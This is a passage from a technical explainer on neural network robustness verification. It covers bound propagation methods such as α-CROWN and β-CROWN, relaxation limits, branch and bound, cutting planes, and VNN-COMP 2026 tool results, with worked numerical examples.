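The minimum of the right-hand side over the ball is 0.5 − |α₁ + α₂ − 1| − |α₁ − α₂|. Because u equals |l|, CROWN's rule sets both slopes to 1, which gives a lower bound of −0.5. Setting both to 0 gives the same bound. With both at 0.5, the right-hand side no longer depends on the input and the bound is 0.5, which is the true minimum of the network's output. α-CROWN therefore certifies this network and CROWN does not.

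To find good slopes, α-CROWN solves a problem with two parts:

maximise over α: the minimum over x in the ball of L(x, α)

L(x, α) is the linear lower bound that the backward pass produces. The formula above gives its minimum over x directly, so only the slopes α need a search. The program computes how this minimum changes with each slope, adjusts the slopes to raise it, and resets any slope below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. In the second network, one step of size 0.5 from CROWN's starting slopes reaches the best bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the bound is still valid if the search stops early, though it may be looser.

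Xu and colleagues compared this search with linear programming, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Earlier verifiers gave a solver three constraints for each unstable neuron: h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the CROWN upper line. These enclose a triangle, so researchers call them the triangle relaxation. If both methods use the same limits l and u, the best choice of slopes gives the same answer as the solver.

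α-CROWN can do better than a solver with fixed limits, because it also optimises the slopes in the backward passes that compute l and u. That shrinks the triangles themselves. It also runs well on graphics processors (GPUs), whereas linear-programming solvers are hard to run in parallel.

### Cost, and the Luna implementation

For one input, the computing time for interval bounds grows in proportion to the number of weights. CROWN's time grows faster, and Zhang and colleagues calculated that it is of order m²n³ for a network with m layers of n neurons each. CROWN runs one backward pass for every layer, and each pass multiplies large matrices at every layer it crosses. Doubling the depth should therefore make the computation take about four times as long, and doubling the width about eight times.

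In practice, running time can grow more slowly than the formula predicts. On one processor core, Zhang and colleagues needed an average of 17 seconds per image for the network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons and 49 seconds for one with six layers of 2,048. The time nearly tripled, while the formula predicts a sixfold increase. Reluplex, the early complete verifier, could take several hours for a network of 300 neurons.

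α-CROWN repeats the whole CROWN calculation each time it adjusts the slopes, so the efficiency of the program matters. The most widely used implementation, auto_LiRPA, is written in Python. In March 2026 LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, presented the first version in C++, which other verifiers can call directly.

Luna first computes intervals, then runs backward passes only where they could tighten those intervals. It skips the first linear layer, for example, because intervals are already exact there, as they were for z₁ and z₂ above. Luna also adds the property to the network as a final linear layer, so it bounds the margin directly instead of subtracting the limits of two scores. Suppose class A scores h₁ + 1 and class B scores h₁, with h₁ between 0 and 2. The margin is always 1, but subtracting B's upper limit from A's lower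 limit would give 1 − 2 = −1.

The search for slopes optimizes only the output limit, so it can loosen the limits of hidden neurons, which may make more neurons unstable. Luna therefore keeps the tightest limits it has found for each hidden neuron and uses them in later passes. This is sound because all of the limits are valid.

LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on 11 of the 16 main benchmarks from the 2025 verification competition. Each program adjusted the slopes 20 times and had 300 seconds per problem. On ordinary processors, Luna completed the analysis for 1,974 of 2,004 problems and auto_LiRPA for 1,887. These totals include problems where the program returned "unknown" without proving the property. Luna's output intervals were narrower on average for five benchmarks, equal for four and at most 0.22% wider for the other two.

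Part of Luna's speed comes from starting faster. On tiny networks it took 0.53 seconds in total, compared with about 4.8 seconds for auto_LiRPA. On safeNLP, a benchmark of small text classifiers, the averages were 0.47 and 5.10 seconds, so nearly all of the difference was start-up time. A faster start would matter little in the competition, where Ladner and colleagues adjusted the time limits for each tool's start-up time.

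Luna is faster on larger networks, however. On a benchmark of CIFAR-100 image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, Luna averaged 45 seconds and auto_LiRPA 137 seconds on the problems both completed. With a GPU, both programs completed every problem, and Luna was still about 1.5 to 4 times as fast as auto_LiRPA, depending on the benchmark. Luna can optimise slopes only for ReLU so far, and it does not yet support some operations that transformers need.

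### The convex relaxation barrier

Better slopes cannot close every gap between the computed limit and the true minimum. At the input (1, 0) in the first network, z₁ and z₂ are both 1. The true outputs are h₁ = h₂ = 1, but each neuron's triangle allows values up to 1.5. The linear program therefore allows h₁ + h₂ = 3, and solving it gives the same limit as CROWN, 0.5, although the true minimum is 1.5. The error comes from treating the two neurons separately, since each triangle is already as small as it can be for one neuron.

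*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that this problem limits a whole family of methods. A relaxation is convex if it allows every point on the straight line between any two points it allows. Intervals, zonotopes, CROWN and the triangle relaxation are all convex and treat each ReLU separately. None of them can give tighter bounds than linear programming with the tightest possible triangle at every neuron.

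To find out how much this matters in practice, Salman and colleagues calculated that best possible limit for a range of networks. They solved linear programs for each hidden neuron's limits and then for the margin, using more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The following results are for handwritten digits and a network with only two hidden layers of 100 neurons:

| Training | ℓ∞ radius | Accuracy under PGD | Certified by exact solver | Certified by best triangle relaxation | Certified by fast relaxation |
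|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 79.63% | 51.33% | 34.30% | 24.15% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 84.14% | 65.63% | 38.41% | 28.66% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 86.61% | 85.55% | 82.76% | 81.68% |

The fast relaxation chooses its slopes by a fixed rule, much as CROWN does. For the adversarially trained network, the best triangle relaxation certifies ten percentage points more inputs than the fast relaxation, but the exact solver certifies another 27 points beyond that. The exact solver reached its one-hour time limit on the first two networks, so it may have missed some robust inputs. Since α-CROWN uses the same triangles, it can improve on the fast relaxation but cannot certify more inputs than the best triangle relaxation.

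By contrast, on the network with certified training, even the fast relaxation comes within four points of the exact answer. The barrier matters most to someone who has to certify an existing network, and Salman and colleagues accept that it may not matter much to someone who can choose how to train the network.

They also estimated the largest certifiable radius for ten images from each dataset. For ordinary and adversarially trained digit networks, the smallest harmful change PGD found was 1.5 to 5 times the largest radius the relaxations could certify. Some of that gap may exist because PGD missed smaller harmful changes.

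### Relaxing more than one neuron at a time

One way past the barrier is to treat each neuron separately but consider all of its inputs, rather than only their weighted sum as the triangle does. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) developed such a relaxation, and a fast version of it proved more than the best possible triangle-based method on a set of test networks. The small network shows why this can help. Since x₁ is at most 1, h₁ cannot exceed 1 + x₂, and h₂ cannot exceed 1 − x₂. Adding these gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, so the margin is at least 1.5, which is its exact minimum.

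Multi-neuron relaxations describe the joint behaviour of a group of neurons, so in the example they can include the constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 directly. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) compared the methods on functions of one input made up of straight-line pieces. It showed that any such function can be represented by a single-layer network that a multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly. For the triangle relaxation and DeepPoly, it showed the same for convex functions, where intervals fail.

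It was possible that a large enough group of neurons would remove the barrier altogether. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that it does not. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1:

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

output = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|

Additional ReLU neurons can compute the absolute values. The input (−1, −1) gives (u₁, u₂) = (2, 0), and the input (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). Any convex relaxation that includes these two points must also include their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output is 0. But no input produces (1, 1), and the true minimum of the output is 1. Treating all the neurons in a layer jointly doesn't help, because the relaxation of the next layer must still start from a convex set.

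Mao and colleagues showed that this error can be arbitrarily large in other networks. The result also holds for relaxations that cover any fixed number of consecutive layers at once, and for networks with common smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. Multi-neuron relaxations are more precise in practice than the triangle relaxation but need much more computation.

One way to make relaxations exact is to rewrite the network with extra ReLU neurons, so that it computes the same function in a form that suits the relaxation. This doesn't always work for single-neuron relaxations. For example, the triangle relaxation can't exactly bound any ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs.

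The other way is to divide the inputs into convex regions and bound each one separately. In the example from Mao and colleagues, dividing the square at x₂ = 0 separates the inputs that produce (2, 0) from those that produce (0, 2). The relaxation of each half no longer has to include (1, 1), and the lower limit on the output rises from 0 to about 0.67. With enough regions, the limit reaches the true minimum of 1. Single-neuron relaxations can also become exact this way, but they may need more regions.

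## Settling the cases that bounds leave open

When an attack finds no counterexample and the computed bound is negative, a complete verifier splits the problem into cases. In the earlier two-neuron network, x₁ and x₂ range from −1 to 1, and the neurons receive z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. If the margin is lowered to 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, the prediction is still robust because the margin's true minimum is 0.5, but CROWN's lower bound, 0.5 − x₁, falls to −0.5 at x₁ = 1.

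Suppose the verifier splits on the first neuron. If that neuron is off, h₁ is exactly 0, and only h₂ needs the upper line 0.5z₂ + 1:

margin ≥ 2.5 − 0 − (0.5z₂ + 1) = 1.5 − 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂

This is lowest at (1, −1), where it equals 0.5, which settles the case. If the neuron is on, h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂:

margin ≥ 2.5 − (x₁ + x₂) − (0.5z₂ + 1) = 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂

At (1, 1) this is −0.5, so the verifier splits again, on the second neuron. That leaves three cases:

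| First neuron | Second neuron | Lower bound on the margin | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On or off | 1.5 − 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.5 |
| On | Off | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 |
| On | On | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 |

These cases cover every input, so the prediction is certified. Two neurons have four on/off patterns, but the verifier did not need to separate the two patterns in the first row.

Branch and bound can settle the cases that bounds leave open. The verifier keeps a list of open cases and computes a bound for each. It drops a case if the bound is positive, stops if it finds a counterexample, and otherwise splits the case in two. Once a case fixes every unstable neuron, the network is linear within that case, and a linear program gives the exact minimum. A network with k unstable neurons needs at most 2ᵏ final cases, so the method is complete for ReLU networks but can take far too long.

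### Why the worst case is hard

No known method avoids this growth for every network, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP.

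The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that every clause, such as "p or q or not r", is satisfied. The SAT ReLU benchmark turns such formulas into networks. According to Ladner and colleagues, a formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons, and two outputs.

Here is a network of that shape for the formula "(p or q or r) and (not p or not q or not r)". Each input ranges from 0, for false, to 1, for true. One neuron per clause detects a violation:

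k₁ = ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

k₂ = ReLU(p + q + r − 2)

y₁ = 1 − k₁ − k₂

k₁ is 1 if all three variables are false, and k₂ is 1 if all three are true. So when every input is exactly 0 or 1, the output y₁ reaches 1 only if both clauses hold.

Fractions would spoil this. Setting every input to 0.5 gives y₁ = 1, and the same trick would "satisfy" any 3-SAT formula, even a contradictory one. The second output rules them out with two more neurons per input:

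y₂ = the sum, over all inputs p, of ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1)

Each term is 0 when the input is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network has c + 2v = 2 + 6 = 8 hidden neurons. The query is whether some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, and (1, 0, 0) does. Such an input exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a verifier that was fast on all ReLU networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

A counterexample consists of real numbers, and *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) points out that a proof that the problem is in NP can't rely on guessing them without a limit on how long they are to write down. The proof can instead guess an on/off pattern and use a linear program to check whether any counterexample produces that pattern. The same paper shows that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with just one layer and simple specifications. An expanded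 version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends membership in NP to every piecewise linear activation function.

Until October 2026, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) also supported a claim about how slow the worst case must be. ETH states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for n variables, for some fixed c above 0. Since the encoding uses one input per variable, ETH implied that worst-case verification time must grow exponentially with the number of inputs. OpenAI then refuted ETH with an algorithm that beats this limit. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another, which an internal Claude model found. The "o(n)" means that the exponent grows more slowly than n.

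Lower bounds that assumed ETH have lost their support, though they could still be true, as Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Verification remains NP-complete, because NP-completeness doesn't depend on ETH.

The new algorithms won't speed up verifiers either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is a plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

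NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many actual problems are much easier. The SAT ReLU benchmark encodes 100 formulas as networks with up to 700 hidden neurons. The formulas have up to 100 variables and five times as many clauses. In the 2026 competition, four verifiers solved all 100, with a limit of about 100 seconds for each.

### Reluplex and aircraft collision avoidance

Guy Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a system that tells an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Five inputs describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. Five outputs score the possible advisories, and the system picks the one with the lowest score. Each property they checked covers a range of situations. One requires that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays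 below a fixed limit.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It treats a neuron's input z and output h as separate variables and at first leaves out the rule that h = ReLU(z). It finds values that meet all the linear conditions, then adjusts those that break the rule.

In the two-neuron network, a counterexample needs h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2.5. Reluplex might start from x = (0, 0) with h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0.5, although both outputs should be 0 there. Moving to x = (1, 1) raises z₁ to 2 and repairs the first neuron. The second is still inconsistent, with z₂ = 0 but h₂ = 0.5. Lowering h₂ to 0 repairs it but brings the sum below 2.5, so the program has to adjust something else. If it keeps repairing the same neuron, it splits on that neuron. This procedure is meant to avoid splitting on most neurons.

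The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition used 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds each, and three verifiers solved them all. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that runs only an attack (PGD) and two bounding methods (CROWN and α-CROWN), solved 92, so about half of the problems need more than these methods.

### Mixed-integer programming

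Another approach is to hand the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Vincent Tjeng, Kai Xiao and Russ Tedrake used one in 2019 to evaluate robustness. Each unstable neuron, with lower limit l and upper limit u on its input z, gets a switch a and five constraints:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u × a

h ≤ z − l × (1 − a)

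a is 0 or 1

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h to equal z, so the neuron is on. If a = 0, the first and third force h to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0, so the neuron is off. Stable neurons don't need the switch a. The solver minimises the margin subject to these constraints and the equations for the linear layers.

A solver first lets each switch take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the constraints into exactly the triangle relaxation. For the two-neuron network, the relaxed minimum is −0.5, at x = (1, 0) with both switches at 0.75. The solver then sets a switch to 0 in one branch and to 1 in the other, and eventually reaches the true minimum of 0.5.

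The relaxation is looser when the limits l and u are further apart. When z = 1, it lets h reach 1.5 with limits of −2 and 2, but 10.5 with limits of −20 and 20. α,β-CROWN therefore computes tight limits with α-CROWN before it passes a problem to a mixed-integer solver. It uses the solver only for smaller networks.

### β-CROWN

Larger networks need a bound that a GPU can compute for many cases at once. Ordinary CROWN can bound a case by fixing the outputs of the split neurons, as in the table above, but it doesn't account for the way the split also restricts the inputs. In 2021, Shiqi Wang and colleagues introduced β-CROWN, which accounts for this restriction.

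Suppose a case has z₁ = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, and the backward pass for some network gives:

margin ≥ 0.8 − x₁ − 0.5x₂

Over the whole square this falls to −0.7, at (1, 1). But that input isn't in the case, because x₁ + x₂ is 2 there. β-CROWN adds the split constraint to the bound, multiplied by a number β that can't be negative:

margin ≥ 0.8 − x₁ − 0.5x₂ + β(x₁ + x₂)

In this case, x₁ + x₂ is never positive, so the added term can only lower the right-hand side, and the inequality holds for every β ≥ 0. The verifier can then easily find the minimum of the right-hand side over the whole square, and search for the β that makes this minimum highest. With β = 0.5, the right-hand side becomes 0.8 − 0.5x₁, whose minimum of 0.3 settles the case.

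Each split neuron has its own β. The program adjusts the β values together with the slopes α by gradient steps, which explains the name α,β-CROWN. It can stop adjusting them at any time and still have a valid bound.

### Which neuron to split

Choosing a poor neuron to split near the top of the search can double the remaining work, because the verifier must repeat much of the same analysis in both branches. Filtered smart branching, the common heuristic in α,β-CROWN, shortlists neurons using a quickly computed score, then tries a split on each and compares the resulting bounds.

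Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, tested whether it pays to look two splits ahead. Their method simulates the splits, scores the results and then undoes them. In one version, the score depends on how many other neurons become stable. If a split fixes m neurons in one branch and n in the other, its score is:

m × n / (m + n + 1)

A split that fixes nine neurons in one branch and one in the other scores about 0.8, while a split that fixes five in each scores about 2.3. The formula gives balanced splits higher scores because the verifier has to finish both branches.

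The simulations take time, so Davis and colleagues used them only for the first five rounds or levels of the search, then went back to the usual heuristic. In α,β-CROWN, this made branch and bound 15% to 24% faster on average, depending on the network, for image classifiers trained on three datasets. The number of problems the tool solved rose only from 411 to 413.

Lookahead's gains varied more in Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. On a benchmark of properties about neuron activation patterns, it raised the number of solved problems from 30 to 47 out of 235. On three of the four handwritten-digit networks, the totals changed by at most six out of 500, and in two comparisons they fell slightly. Solving time rose from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds on one easy problem and fell from 538 to 66 seconds on one hard problem, so lookahead is worth using mainly when the search would otherwise be long.

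The simulations can also reveal stable neurons. If a neuron is on in both branches of a simulated split, it must be on everywhere, so Marabou can treat it as stable from then on.

### When to split inputs and when to split neurons

A verifier can also divide the range of an input. In the two-neuron network, splitting the range of x₁ at 0 and then the right-hand part at 0.5 gives three boxes. CROWN's lower bounds for them are about 1.17, 0.7 and 0.1, all positive, so this also certifies the prediction. Smaller boxes narrow the limits of every neuron, which brings the upper and lower lines closer together. The choice of input matters too, because halving x₂ first leaves a lower bound of about −0.17 in both halves.

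Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs once produces 32 boxes. Doing the same for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes, and halving the range of a single pixel barely changes any bound. Splitting neurons usually works better for images, because each split removes the approximation error of a neuron the verifier picked for its influence on the margin.

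The number of inputs is a more reliable guide to whether splitting inputs is practical than the size of the network. The cGAN networks have up to 68 million parameters, but only five of their inputs vary, so splitting inputs is still an option. Small problems do tend to have few inputs, however. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the verifier PyRAT, which splits inputs on smaller networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

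A verifier can split inputs and neurons at the same time, as CORA does. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines a case in general as a subset of the inputs together with a set of fixed neurons.

How hard a network is to verify by neuron splitting depends on how the network is written as well as on the function it computes. A program called Relusplitter makes harder test problems by rewriting a network so that stable neurons become unstable, without changing any output. For example, a neuron whose input z ranges from 1 to 3 is always on. Its output equals 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z), so two unstable neurons can replace it.

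### Clip-and-Verify

β-CROWN uses the split constraints to improve the final bound. In principle it could also improve the limits of the hidden neurons in each case, but there are far too many of them. Existing programs therefore computed those limits once at the start and kept them, even deep in the search, where a case covers only a small part of the inputs. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, found two cheap ways to update them. Both use linear constraints that the verifier has already computed.

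Relaxed clipping shrinks the box of inputs. CROWN's first bound for the two-neuron network was 0.5 − x₁. That is negative overall, but it does prove the property wherever x₁ is below 0.5. Any counterexample must have x₁ ≥ 0.5, so the verifier can discard the rest of the square. In the remaining box z₁ and z₂ range from −0.5 to 2 instead of −2 to 2, and each upper line becomes 0.8z + 0.4:

margin ≥ 2.5 − (0.8z₁ + 0.4) − (0.8z₂ + 0.4) = 1.7 − 1.6x₁

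This is at least 0.1, so the prediction is certified without any split. Clipping directly produced the box that input splitting reached after two steps.

For a constraint a·x + c ≤ 0, the verifier finds the furthest value that each input can take while the others take their most favourable values. A short formula gives each of these values, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the network has three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons. Updating the neurons' limits for the smaller box takes 0.3 seconds per case, while a full new bound propagation can take 10 seconds.

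Complete clipping tightens the limits of selected neurons directly. Like β-CROWN, it finds the best multiplier β for a constraint, but it does so without gradient steps. In the β-CROWN example above, the minimum over the square is 0.8 − |β − 1| − |β − 0.5|, which has corners at β = 0.5 and β = 1. The best β can be found at a corner or at 0, so the verifier only has to sort the corners and find where the slope changes sign. With several constraints, it optimises one multiplier at a time.

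This takes 0.0028 seconds per round on a GPU. Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, took 2.47 seconds to reach comparable accuracy when limited to ten iterations.

Zhou and colleagues added both methods to α,β-CROWN and counted cases on three competition benchmarks where verifiers usually split inputs. The benchmarks were ACAS Xu, lsnc, which covers the stability of neural-network controllers, and NN4Sys, which covers networks that run parts of databases and video streaming. The times are totals for all the properties each version proved.

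| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping after each split | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.15 million cases, 281 s | 2.56 million, 150 s | 1.53 million, 169 s |
| lsnc | 142 million cases, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.33 million, 84 s |
| NN4Sys | 4.44 million cases, 1,581 s | 2.30 million, 1,166 s | 2.14 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping removed 96% of the cases on lsnc, but the running time fell by only 27% because each case took longer. On NN4Sys, it made the verifier almost twice as slow. The number of cases is therefore a poor measure of progress without the running time. Across these benchmarks, clipping let the verifier prove only one more property, on ACAS Xu.

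The benefit of clipping is clearer on harder problems. Three tasks required proof, within three days, that a controller keeps a system stable over a large region of states. Zhou and colleagues report that relaxed clipping cut the time on the easiest task, balancing a pole on a cart, from 1,602 seconds to 484, and complete clipping cut it to 142. For a drone moving in two dimensions, α,β-CROWN without clipping ran out of time. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours, after 2.6 billion cases, and complete clipping in 22 hours, after 1.1 billion. For a larger region of the drone's states, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

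### Cutting planes

Like splitting, a cutting plane, or cut, excludes some impossible combinations of neuron values, but it doesn't create new cases. It is a linear inequality that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but some points in the relaxation don't. For example, adding the joint constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 on the two-neuron network raises the lower bound from −0.5 to 0.5, and no split is necessary.

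The hard part is finding good cuts. GCP-CROWN can take them from a mixed-integer solver, which routinely generates them, and add them to bound propagation on a GPU. BICCOS derives them from the branch-and-bound search. Suppose the search has proved the property for the case where neurons 3 and 8 are both on. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them off. Written with the switches from the mixed-integer program, this gives the cut a₃ + a₈ ≤ 1, which the verifier can use in every remaining case.

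Zhou and colleagues compared these methods on image benchmarks where the verifier splits neurons, using the same hardware for each. The table gives the number of properties each method proved, and the last row gives the most that any method could have proved.

| Method | oval22 (30 problems) | CIFAR-100 (200) | TinyImageNet (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 20 | 119 | 135 |
| β-CROWN with clipping | 22 | 126 | 140 |
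| BICCOS | 25 | 121 | 138 |
| BICCOS with clipping | 27 | 131 | 144 |
| Upper limit | 29 | 168 | 157 |

GCP-CROWN also proved 25 of the oval22 properties but took about 64 seconds for each, twice as long as BICCOS. Cuts help most on oval22, while clipping adds more on the two larger benchmarks. Combining cuts with clipping proved the most on all three, so the two methods seem to complement each other. On CIFAR-100, at most 37 of the problems that the combination left unproved could have a proof.

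### Learning from conflicts

NeuralSAT uses a similar idea, borrowing from programs that solve logical formulas. It represents each neuron's state as a true/false variable and decides these one at a time. After each decision, it bounds the network to check whether a counterexample is still possible. If not, it has found a conflict and identifies which decisions caused it.

Suppose NeuralSAT has set neuron 3 on, neuron 5 off and neuron 8 on, and the bounds then rule out a counterexample. If the analysis shows that the setting of neuron 5 wasn't needed for this result, the program records the clause "neuron 3 is off or neuron 8 is off". Whenever it later turns neuron 3 on, it can turn neuron 8 off without exploring the case where neuron 8 is on. The cut a₃ + a₈ ≤ 1 expresses the same fact. NeuralSAT uses the clause to skip cases, whereas BICCOS uses the cut to tighten the bounds of the cases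 that remain.

Conflict learning works well when the problem is mostly logical. NeuralSAT was one of the four verifiers that solved every SAT ReLU problem in 2026. It also solved 183 of the 186 ACAS Xu problems, and its developers say it needs no tuning for individual benchmarks. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, where tight bounds for large networks matter more, it proved fewer properties than α,β-CROWN (104 versus 127).

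Learned clauses can also save work across several queries. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) applies them to a series of related queries, such as those in a search for the largest certifiable radius around an image. If neurons 3 and 8 can't both be on in any counterexample within a radius of 0.02, the same holds within 0.01, because the smaller ball contains no new inputs. A search that starts with a large radius and works down can therefore keep every clause it learns. Clauses learned at a smaller radius may not hold at a larger one.

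## Choosing a verification tool

Several public programs combine the attacks, bounds and splitting methods described so far. The broadest comparison of them is the 2026 edition of the annual competition VNN-COMP, in which Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on 3,618 problems from 30 benchmarks. The regular track had 3,373 problems from the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants had voted for. The other six formed an extended track.

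Each team chose one of three types of rented Amazon machine that cost about the same. One type has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and the other two have a GPU but fewer processors. Ten of the 13 tools ran on the newer of the two GPU types.

A tool gets 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each wrong one. The organisers then express its total on each benchmark as a percentage of the best tool's. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, α,β-CROWN earned 1,600 points and NeuralSAT 1,370, so their scores were 100 and 85.6. Every benchmark counts equally, so each of the 12 control problems in cersyve is worth 8.3 points in the final score, while each of the 1,080 problems in safeNLP is worth less than 0.1.

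| Tool | Regular-track score | Counterexamples found | Properties reported as proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 963 | 1,028 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 898 | 878 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,022 | 1,026 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,045 | 632 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 |
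| SobolBox | 450.8 | 355 | 204 |

α,β-CROWN came first or tied for first on 21 of the 24 regular benchmarks and on all six in the extended track. The order of PyRAT and NeuralSAT is much less certain. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the safeNLP problems but scored zero on that benchmark, because the organisers penalised 86 of its other answers. If those had counted as "unknown", NeuralSAT would have finished about one point ahead of PyRAT. In the 2025 competition, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third. The reports for both years list the same version of NeuralSAT's code.

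### Vibecheck, a verifier written with an AI coding tool

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that people describe what they want and the AI writes the program. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and optimised slopes with a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs, which they think may be new.

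Vibecheck finished 65.4 points behind α,β-CROWN, which several research groups have developed over many years. It lost 38.9 of those points on one benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, where it found 22 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 36. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck in the regular track.

This is good evidence that an expert no longer needs years of programming to build a competitive verifier. It is weaker evidence of what a newcomer could do, since Bak has worked on verifiers for years and helps to organise the competition, and most of the methods in Vibecheck were already public. But expertise alone doesn't explain the result, because nnenum, an older tool from the same university, came eleventh with 489.3 points.

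### How far simple methods go

Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple as a baseline for the competition. It uses only PGD, CROWN and α-CROWN, and it ran on the machine without a GPU. It solved 1,551 regular-track problems, about half of α,β-CROWN's 3,164.

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, a difference that the overall figure doesn't show. More than half of the problems it solved came from safeNLP, whose networks have one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Excluding safeNLP, SuperSimple solved 728 problems and α,β-CROWN solved 2,084.

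On some benchmarks, simple methods solve almost as many problems as the best tools. SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 problems about malware classifiers, and 147 of 180 on a benchmark of fully connected image classifiers, where the best tools solved 152. It proved nothing on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, but the designers of those benchmarks had already removed the images that CROWN could certify. For an ordinary test set, it therefore makes sense to try an attack and α-CROWN first, then use branch and bound on the remaining problems.

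### Layers, hardware and licences

A verifier only works on networks whose layers it can process. The table shows the number of regular benchmarks on which each tool solved at least one problem, a rough measure of how many kinds of network the tool supports.

| Tool | Benchmarks with a solved problem, of 24 | Hardware | Outside licence | Meaning of "proved" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 24 | GPU or CPU | Gurobi, for some problems | Proof |
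| Vibecheck | 24 | GPU | Gurobi | Proof |
| PyRAT | 24 | GPU or CPU | Closed source, free for academic research | Proof |
| NeuralSAT | 22 | GPU | Gurobi | Proof |
| n2v | 20 | GPU or CPU | None | Proof or statistical guarantee |
| NNV | 19 | Mostly CPU | MATLAB | Proof or statistical guarantee |
| CORA | 13 | GPU | MATLAB | Proof |
| SobolBox | 11 | CPU | None | No guarantee |

α,β-CROWN and PyRAT both handle convolutional and recurrent networks and transformers, with smooth functions such as the sigmoid as well as ReLU. α,β-CROWN also supports sines and cosines. PyRAT's developers, at the French research institute CEA-List and the company OCamlPro, say that its bounds allow for rounding errors when it runs on a CPU. Bright came seventh although it supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks.

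NNV scored less than half as much as α,β-CROWN but covers kinds of network and property that the competition leaves out. Tumlin and colleagues describe support for graph networks, video classifiers and fairness properties. NNV can also verify that a network's predictions stay the same when its weights change slightly, for example when they are rounded to save memory. In one test, the weights of one layer in a digit classifier could change by 0.2% of their range, about the error from rounding to 8 bits. NNV certified 69 of 100 images, while an earlier method certified 13.

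The tools also differ in how much tuning they need. NNV's team chose a different approach for each benchmark, whereas NeuralSAT runs without such tuning. Most verifiers have dozens of settings, and many users won't have the expertise to choose them well.

### When "proved" does not mean proof

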